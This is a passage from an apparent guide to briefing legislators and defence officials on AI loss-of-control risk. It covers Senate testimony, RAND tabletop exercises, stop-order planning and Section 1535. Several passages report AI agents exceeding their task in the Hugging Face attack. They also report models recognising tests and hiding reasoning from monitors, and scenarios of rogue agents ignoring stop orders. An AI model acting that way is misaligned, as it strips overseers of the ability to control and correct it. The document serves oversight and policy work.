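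The content of the statement they signed also matters. Its first sentence reports that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which even a sceptic could sign as an accurate report. The next part commits signatories to more by declaring that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". The last asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, which a member of the governing party could easily support.

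About 46 of the signatories sit in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Two months later the Commons had not considered it. Ministers will largely decide whether it passes. According to lgonza's figures, between late 2024 and the end of 2025 ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

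The record of Green-Lowe's group in the United States is less encouraging. In under two years its small staff held 406 congressional meetings and wrote a complete model bill. Three offices accepted its suggested edits to their own bills, which is a better sign of influence than the meetings are, although he could not name the offices without breaching Washington's norms. None of the three bills passed. He blames an unusually unproductive Congress, and he may be right, but he was writing an appeal for donations to keep the group open.

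### Two randomised trials

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to two kinds of help with policy on children and families. Some offices received only publicly available research. In the others, a trained go-between asked staff what they were working on and what they needed to know, then arranged meetings with suitable researchers. The team also randomised the 226 researchers who volunteered, to test how training and support affected them.

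Over the next six months, 23 per cent more of the offices with the go-between introduced at least one bill that used the language of research. The figure counts offices, though people sometimes take it to mean 23 per cent more bills. It is unclear whether it is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. About 65 per cent of all the offices introduced such a bill. If the groups were equal in size, a relative increase would mean about 72 per cent of offices with the go-between and 58 per cent of those without, while a difference in percentage points would mean about 77 and 54 per cent. The two groups were equally likely to introduce bills on children and families, so the meetings seem to have changed how staff wrote bills, not how many they wrote.

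The offices with the go-between also rated research about 7 per cent more useful for understanding an issue, but no more useful for deciding policy directly. The trial counted a bill that merely called for a new study as using research, and did not track whether bills became law. Crowley's team was also testing its own programme. Crowley and Scott (2023), in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, report similar results in state legislatures and in other policy areas, including drug abuse and human trafficking.

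*SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheaper method, email, that some of the same researchers tested later. They assigned about 3,000 state legislators to receive one or two short emails a week from researchers during the Covid-19 pandemic, up to 75 in all, and about 1,000 to receive none. Each email linked to a fact sheet and included an offer to answer questions. The legislators who received the emails published an estimated 24 per cent more social media posts about Covid that used research language, but the absolute effect was small. They averaged 1.59 such posts over 16 months, against 1.36 in the other group, and about 70 per cent of all the legislators published none. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate.

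The legislators who received the emails posted 69 per cent less about creating or sharing new knowledge, which should worry anybody who wants a legislature to pay for research. (The paper's summary gives the reduction as 31 per cent, but the ratio in its results is 0.31, which means 69 per cent less.) Scott and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of findings may have made more studies seem unnecessary. Such posts were rare in both groups, so the difference could be due to chance, but an expert would be wise to explain what remains unknown as well as what researchers have found.

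Both programmes also began with questions that legislative staff were already asking, whereas a warning about loss of control usually begins with the expert. The trials are therefore good evidence for listening first and for connecting offices with researchers, but weaker evidence that an office will take up a danger it never asked about. In a more direct test, which Scott and colleagues cite, legislators who received a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60 per cent more likely to support it, though that briefing also concerned a bill that already existed.

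### Five minutes before the Senate

A hearing gives a witness less time and a larger audience than a briefing does. On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. His published testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), is about 900 words long, which is a fast pace for five minutes.

He established his standing in three sentences, saying that forecasting AI had been part of his job at OpenAI, that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and that he now ran a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project.

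He then explained that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, so that AI systems would design their successors. Today, he said, people are like managers with AI employees. After that change, they would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on explanations the AIs had written. The comparison needs no technical terms and suggests how little the people in charge might see. It would have less effect on the British parliamentarian who trusted boards to stop anything dangerous.

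He forecast about a 50 per cent chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He called this a personal guess, but people can check it because he gave an event and a date. However, he gave no probability for the disaster he feared would follow. Without one more sentence to distinguish the two, a senator who was half listening could easily have thought the chance of disaster was 50 per cent.

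He cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger had already begun on a small scale, because the agents knew they were exceeding their task and carried on. He feared that people might not notice if far more capable systems did the same. Models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and they are getting better at hacking, which makes them better at hiding what they have done.

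Kokotajlo said that behaviour in tests would soon give "almost no evidence" of behaviour in new situations. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was on the same panel and recommended independent tests throughout a model's development. The two positions are compatible, since tests can still catch cruder failures and Hobbhahn also wanted closer monitoring. But a hostile senator could have asked why Congress should require tests that would soon be nearly worthless. Witnesses who broadly agree should look for such apparent conflicts before the hearing.

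Kokotajlo spent the last quarter of his time on two requests. He wanted far more transparency, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents, for six days. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park while the owners refuse to discuss the other dinosaur escapes. The comparison is memorable, but a staffer can't tell from the word "transparency" who must report what, or when. He could have pointed to a bill that another senator had tried to pass the day before. The bill would have given the leading developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident to the government, or 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

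He also asked the government to make companies use a smaller share of their computing power for AI research and development. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for this, and suggested 10 per cent as an example, which would be a cut of four-fifths. He said that if the policy worked, progress towards automated research should visibly slow. He did not say which agency would measure companies' computing use or what law would allow it to do so. A company could also get around the limit by relabelling ordinary research as safety research, which he wanted to protect.

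### China and liability

The senators spent much of the hearing on China and legal liability, neither of which his prepared statement had mentioned. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because the United States could fall behind if it slowed down and China didn't. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said more bluntly, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

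Another senator, Ruben Gallego, replied by asking why a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents loose in its own economy. This is a fair point, but it only partly answers Ernst, because a government can want obedient AI and also want it quickly. A witness could instead separate the two requests: "Slowing these companies down might shrink our lead, but making them report when their agents break into somebody's computers would hardly affect it. If you're worried about China, I'd start with the reporting requirement."

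Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why that shouldn't apply to AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law on negligence and defective products might cover some cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually depends on what a person intended. Ohm urged the senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays whether or not it was careless.

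Liability appeals to legislators because voters understand it and it needs no new agency. It works less well for the largest dangers. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of the bill, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Nobody can sue over an incident that stays hidden, either, so a witness who wants transparency can tell Senator Hawley that a court can't make a company pay for a break-in that nobody reported.

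Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, gave the senators a simpler example. An AI system had guided an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The case has little bearing on loss of control, but every senator could ask whether their local water utility had changed its default passwords too.

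### Hearings, private briefings and demonstrations

The Senate's first prominent hearing on the dangers of chatbots, in May 2023, shows how easily a warning can fail to get across in public. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier description of superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, which was hardly more specific. A witness who believes that AI could kill everyone has to correct a senator who politely assumes the witness means something milder.

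Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing that July, with Bengio and Dario Amodei among the witnesses, and in September they published a one-page framework for a law. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that they had never developed it in detail. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the two senators had a bill and were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

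On 16 September 2026, Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private, hour-long briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. His letter to colleagues said that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). Senators can ask basic questions more comfortably without cameras, much as García Martínez's parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly" ones. No public record shows who changed their mind. Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but he had been one of the speakers.

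A public hearing can also put pressure on people who stay away. Altman declined to appear in September 2026, and Hawley was able to say so in front of reporters.

Demonstrations suit listeners who find AI abstract. In February 2025, Green-Lowe's group brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to show staffers interactive examples of AI risks, and Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. House members attended a demonstration in April 2026. García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. But the presenter chooses what the audience sees, and one vivid failure can't show how often a model fails, so an honest presenter will say how many attempts it took to produce.

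### Attention and action in 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported a bill by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran to let the Department of Homeland Security halt AI models in a "loss-of-control scenario". Six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had called for the government to test powerful models. Legislators rarely write a bill in two days, so the sponsors had probably started work before the disclosure. The attack drew attention to their ideas, which gives experts a good reason to prepare draft wording before an incident.

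AI safety received more attention in September, but Congress passed no law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, on the 10th, senators from both parties seemed about a week from introducing a safety bill. They were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By the 29th the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic partner, both told Everett and Gold that there would be no committee action before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

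That same day Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said that any federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. Meanwhile, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the commitment made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and said that some of its steps might become law "over time". The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, praised the companies' principles and promised no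 legislation.

An expert can use these events as a scale for judging how much an office has really done.

| What the office does | Example from 2026 | What it has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a statement | Leading Democrats called for restrictions in November (Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*) | A position it can quietly drop |
| Publishes principles | Maria Cantwell proposed a federal role in testing in October | A direction, without legal text |
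| Introduces a bill | Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" | Text that colleagues can amend or ignore |
| Forces a public answer | Warner's request and Cruz's objection | Time on the floor, and an opponent's reasons on the record |
| Gets a committee to approve a bill | Cruz and Klobuchar could not do so before the election | Colleagues' votes |

The White House commitment is hard to place on this scale. It may change what companies do sooner than any bill would, but it is voluntary, and a later president or chief executive could abandon it.

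Later events don't show whether the briefings worked. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, a week after the private briefing (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But Sanders already had a bill to pause AI development when he sent the invitations, and he had promised the ban before the experts spoke. The stalled talks don't prove that the briefing failed either, because Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, on the morning of the briefing, that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone.

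An expert can learn more from her own briefings if she writes down each office's position before she visits. If an office later introduces an amendment, she can compare its wording with her draft. If more offices are willing to meet than she has time to see at once, she can draw lots to decide which to see first. Suppose she briefs 30 offices in the spring and leaves another 30 until the autumn. By the summer, nine of the first group support the stop drill, and so do four of the second. A fair estimate is that her briefings won over five offices rather than nine, since four came to support the drill without one. With so few offices, even that difference could be due to chance.

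## Briefing defence officials

Defence officials are used to judging enemies, but loss of control may not involve one. An expert who warns them about this risk has to show how it fits their methods, which warning signs to look for, who should respond and how.

### Capability, intent, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out two rules of thumb for national security analysis:

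> Threat = intent × capability
>
> Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to read a ministry's email and has hackers who could do it. The service is the threat, an unpatched server is the vulnerability, and the harm from the stolen messages is the consequence. The ministry can patch the server even though it can't change what the service wants.

Multiplying threat by the other risk factors can hide the risk of losing control of an AI system. If an analyst finds nobody with hostile intent, the threat is zero and so is the risk, however capable the system and however weak the safeguards. Some researchers expect advanced AI to pursue aims of its own, which would count as a kind of intent. But critics object that the laboratory evidence for this comes from artificial tests, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. A briefer who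 relies on that evidence will therefore fail to persuade some of her audience.

Defence officials already know about harm that no enemy caused. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had little time to question the classification. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too fast for people to intervene. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and nuclear plants were more hopeful, because crews there avoid most accidents by looking for small faults and letting the people closest to a problem stop work. An officer who has served on a carrier will understand a stop order without needing to learn any theory of AI.

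The briefer can therefore discuss how likely an AI agent is to act outside its orders for any reason, including a software fault, a careless instruction, a hacker or aims of its own, rather than focusing on hostile intent. In an invented example, the agents on a network have a 20 per cent chance of seriously exceeding their orders in a given year, and a stop order then has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance of both is 2 per cent. If the resulting accident would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A better stop control that fails only 2 per cent of the time would cut this to $2 million.

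The factors can also rise together. If the supplier installs more capable agents that are three times as likely to exceed their orders and three times as likely to defeat the stop control, the chance of an accident rises ninefold, to 18 per cent. An analyst who updated only one of the two figures would estimate 6 per cent.

Some officials may prefer to compare an AI model to an insider threat, an employee who misuses legitimate access. Defence ministries already limit what each employee can reach, keep logs and require two people for the most dangerous tasks. These precautions work regardless of the employee's motive. The comparison has limits because an employee can't run as a thousand copies, and a background check on an AI model is much less informative than one on a person.

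### From a warning to a plan

Military planners prepare for many events they think unlikely. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) point out that the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine overturned presidents' priorities, although policymakers could have foreseen many of the trends behind them. They recommend also preparing for AI crises, whether or not one expects AI to advance quickly.

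A plan needs indicators, which are things that somebody can observe. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) has good examples, though for a different danger. Banks asked the Pentagon how it would detect a secret Chinese AI project, and suggested tracking electricity, cooling, shipments of chips and the layout of buildings. "Misalignment" is not an indicator in this sense, because nobody on a night shift can see it. For the invented warning about agents that ignore a stop order, a plan might look like this:

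| Indicator | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens files outside its permissions | The network's duty officer | Remove its access and save its logs |
| An agent is still running a minute after a stop order | The commander whose unit uses it | Cancel its passwords and halt every agent built on the same model |
| Agents on several networks ignore stop orders | US Cyber Command | Disconnect those networks and switch to manual procedures |
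| The agents are running on computers outside the department | The National Security Council | Ask cloud companies to shut the computers down, and warn other governments |

Officials should agree on the thresholds before a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members in an AI crisis. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. Since officials tend to be overconfident, a plan should also list what would show that an alarm was false, such as evidence that an operator never sent the stop order.

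The middle column is the hardest to fill in. Many people could be named there, since "commanders, directors, and agency heads" all remain accountable for the proper use of AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use in 2022, but a Government Accountability Office audit found that it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The Pentagon's main AI office has removed all but two of its leaders from its public website, and a source told Vincent (2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*) that several senior posts there are empty. A briefer should try to get one named post written into the plan, and check shortly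 before the meeting that somebody holds it.

Since September 2026 an executive order has required federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the Chief Digital and AI Office is now the Super Intelligence Office. Officials who hear a warning about superintelligence may therefore think it refers to the chatbots they already use. Briefers should say "AI far more capable than people" instead.

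The invented warning is close to a real question. Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the department's AI platform had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He described how AI had sped up targeting in the war with Iran, but did not mention how anyone would halt the agents. An official with his priorities will probably be more receptive to a warning about reliability than to a call to slow down. RAND (2026), a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, makes this kind of argument. It describes the benefit a country gets from AI as what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, which makes preventing accidents part of competing with China.

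Some officials need little persuading. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department. "Dozens" is a count, not a share, so it can't show how common the view is in the department.

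### Inside a tabletop exercise

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. Defence officials use them often, so an invitation to one needs less explanation than an invitation to a lecture on AI. RAND has used its "Day After" method for such exercises since the 1990s, starting with nuclear proliferation. In 1995 it ran a scenario about information warfare six times in five months, refining it as it went (RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*).

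RAND now applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The scenario closest to loss of control is "Robot Insurgency", which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four times from the spring of 2025. It takes two hours and works like this:

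1. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Nobody has to prepare.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. A cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.
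3. The players question the expert, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.
4. The facilitator moves the story on by a week. Investigators have found that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.
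5. The players recommend new actions and look back at their earlier ones.
6. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the four runs.

Uncertainty about who the attacker was mattered most. Players who blamed China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. Those who suspected terrorists wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Players thought that if the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. A president can't easily ask for that help while mobilising against China.

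The players called a few measures "no-regret" options because they made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An expert who wants a defence ministry to act before people agree about AI could start with this list.

In the second half, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. The players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, since private companies own most of them and foreign firms made many. They wanted a private channel to Beijing set up in advance and rules of engagement for an opponent that operates in computer networks. Two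 groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines, and others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

A briefer would be wrong to tell an official that "the National Security Council" reached these conclusions, or even that officials did. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials took part in the same run, and in another run nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

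### How a scenario can supply its own lesson

By October 2025, RAND researchers had run 52 of these exercises across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total, according to Girven, who works on the series. Besides "Robot Insurgency", the scenarios include "Cyber Surprise", "Two Moonshots" and "Viral Uplift".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with the help of AI, causing a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

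Predd, Chessen and Smith ran the "Two Moonshots" exercise six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025). In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has already built it and asks for government support. In the European exercises, criminals exploit an AI model that the players' own government funded.

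In each case the players asked for something that the scenario had taken away:

| Scenario | What the players lacked | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | The attacker's identity | Faster ways to identify an attacker |
| Viral Uplift | Protection from an unexpected pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| Two Moonshots | Proof of what the AI could do | Government capacity to check such claims |
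| European exercises | A trustworthy assessment of the model | Independent technical evaluation |

These requests may well be sensible, since governments lack most of these things and experienced players can say so with authority. But the designers largely decided which gap the players would notice. If they had made the attacker's identity obvious and the stop controls faulty, the players would probably have asked for better stop controls.

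Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" loss of control because of its potential size, although they say it is unclear how it would happen. The second half of the exercise therefore always reveals a rogue AI rather than a criminal gang or a false alarm. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, though it says donors have no influence over its findings.

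Players bring their own assumptions too. In "Two Moonshots", all the players heard the same story, but those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

A better design would vary the scenario. RAND plans further runs in which some players can identify the attacker quickly, to learn how much that helps. Researchers could also randomly assign groups to face either a rogue AI or a foreign intelligence service, then compare their recommendations. Some wargame designers already collect data from many players for this kind of analysis. War on the Rocks describes one such game, Tantalus, which tests how well threats deter cyberattacks.

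### Dark Winter and what followed

The best-known exercise about an unfamiliar danger is Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in three American cities. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon ran out. After two simulated weeks, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 people had died.

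Nunn described the exercise to a House subcommittee that July. The September 11 attacks followed, and then letters containing anthrax killed five people. In November the government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine, which, with its other supplies, was enough for every American. A year later President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer the vaccine to about half a million health workers. Only about 40,000 civilians took it, because it had known side effects and nobody had seen a case for decades.

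The government ordered 40 million doses of vaccine in 2000, before Dark Winter, so the exercise does not deserve credit for the stockpile. The anthrax letters would have alarmed officials even without the exercise. Dark Winter probably helped them see what to buy once they were frightened and had the money. It cannot have had much effect in the three months before September 11, because the government placed no comparable order in that time.

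The exercise also depended heavily on its designers' assumption that each infected person would infect ten others. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* later that year that the figure in a modern society would be between 3.5 and 6 before any control measures. Starting from the scenario's 3,000 infections, the second round of spread produces 300,000 new cases if each person infects ten others, but 75,000 if each infects five. The designers, led by Tara O'Toole, defended their number by citing past outbreaks in Europe. Players had no way to judge during the exercise whether the assumption was right.

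Other exercises changed less. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved about 950 people and led to 22 recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of them by June 2020, several months into a real pandemic. Many participants presumably believed the lesson, but they had other work to do once they were back at their desks.

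There is even less evidence for AI. Smith and colleagues report what the players said during the exercise, but they do not report measuring the players' beliefs before and after it, or that anyone rewrote a plan as a result. A briefer who runs her own exercise could fill some of this gap with little effort. Before the exercise, she could ask each player in writing who would order a halt to the agents on their network. She could ask again at the end and six months later, when she could also ask to see the written procedure.

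### From a hearing to section 1535

One early warning to the government about AI failed partly because its proposals were so ambitious. In 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, for $250,000 to study the security risks of advanced AI. In a report published in early 2024, Gladstone warned that the worst outcomes could include an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It urged Congress to outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, a limit the department could not have imposed by itself. The State Department said that the report did not represent the government's views, and Congress passed no such law.

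A more modest request did better. On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities*). Mitre listed loss of control among the contingencies that the government should plan for (Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*).

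Four months later Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The timing suggests that the testimony helped, though Rounds may already have had the idea. Members of both chambers put a revised version into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The full text is in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

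The committee's membership barely changed between Rounds's proposal and the final law. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the deputy heads of the armed services sit on it. The drafters removed "general intelligence" from its name, although DefenseScoop used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. They also widened its duties. Rounds had asked mainly how the Pentagon could adopt AGI and how enemies might use it. The final law adds a policy for evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks, and requires the committee to meet at least every three months. The committee must also assess people's ability to override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls".

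The word "threat" raises the same difficulty in Section 1535. The only threat from advanced AI that the committee must analyse is its use by adversaries. Loss of control falls under the passages on reducing risk and on human override. An expert who wants the committee to consider a stop drill should quote the override clause, because officials are more likely to act on a duty they already have.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, so it should have met at least twice by December. It appears to have announced no meetings or findings, though the committee may have met privately, as senior Pentagon groups often do. Stanley, whose post includes a seat on the committee, did not mention it in his written statement to Congress six weeks after the deadline. Banks had asked in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days, but all six topics he suggested were about China.

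The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part by the same date. The committee's authority expires at the end of 2027. An expert can prepare by asking the staff of the Armed Services committees who is writing the unclassified part and whether it will cover human override.

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed going further in the next defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Pentagon to hold exercises on AGI crises, write response plans, and look for gaps in its legal authority. Generals and admirals would learn about the difficulty of controlling AI. The amendment would also require the Pentagon to assess the value of its own secret, centralised project to build AGI, a clause that many safety researchers would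 dread.

### When a warning makes the danger attractive

Harrigan's clause is an example of an attention hazard, the risk that a warning draws others to the dangerous capability it describes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). Briefers have to explain why a capability is powerful, and an official whose job is to acquire powerful capabilities may take the explanation as a recommendation.

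Warning about a weapon can prompt others to pursue it. In a 1999 memo that the journalist Alan Cullison later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The uranium physicists hoped to protect people from a German bomb, and their warning helped to start the American bomb programme.

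RAND's exercises suggest that friendly officials react in a similar way. Players in "Cyber Surprise" responded to a dangerous AI capability by wanting the government to own it. In "Two Moonshots", players often advocated more investment in AI and looser energy rules, and some ideas would have given companies access to classified data. This makes briefing difficult, because a vivid description of a threat might also make a general want the capability. In his 2025 testimony, for example, Mitre asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers "at the touch of a button" (The Washington Times, 2025).

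The usual argument for briefing defence officials about a danger is that rivals will learn of it anyway, so silence only leaves one's own government unprepared. This is clearly true of AI in general. China and the United States both treat leadership in AI as a national priority, so mentioning AGI at the Pentagon will not give China the idea of pursuing it.

The reply is weaker for a specific method. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American codebreaking. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. British government mathematicians had secretly worked out a new kind of encryption by 1973, and American researchers reinvented it only about four years later. Rivals did learn in both cases, but a delay of sixteen years is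 long enough to replace many systems, while a delay of four years may not be.

The reply also fails to address the listener's own temptation to acquire such a system. Telling officials that "whoever builds this first will dominate the century" encourages a race. A briefer can reduce the temptation by explaining that owning an uncontrollable system gives no protection from it. For example, "an agent that ignores stop orders would ignore ours too" gives an officer a reason to be wary of his own side's agents. This argument is honest only when the risk is loss of control. An obedient AI system that could break into any network would be useful to the government that owned it, and officials know that.

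### Secrecy and disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their AI systems had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

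The companies replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reason to want such findings for its own use as well as reason to want them fixed. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to exploit it. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used the same flaw to disrupt British hospitals. There is no public evidence that the agency wants to exploit the new weaknesses, but the Windows case shows that a government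 may not be able to secure a dangerous method it keeps.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument seems strong here, since two competing companies already had findings to report, but it doesn't settle how long to wait before publishing. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but replacing a cipher may take banks, hospitals and armies many years.

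Secrecy also prevents the public from checking the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat. An independent expert who could find a mistake in it may never see the evidence. Trusted reviewers from outside the companies and the NSA could help, provided they are allowed to say publicly whether they agree with the assurance.

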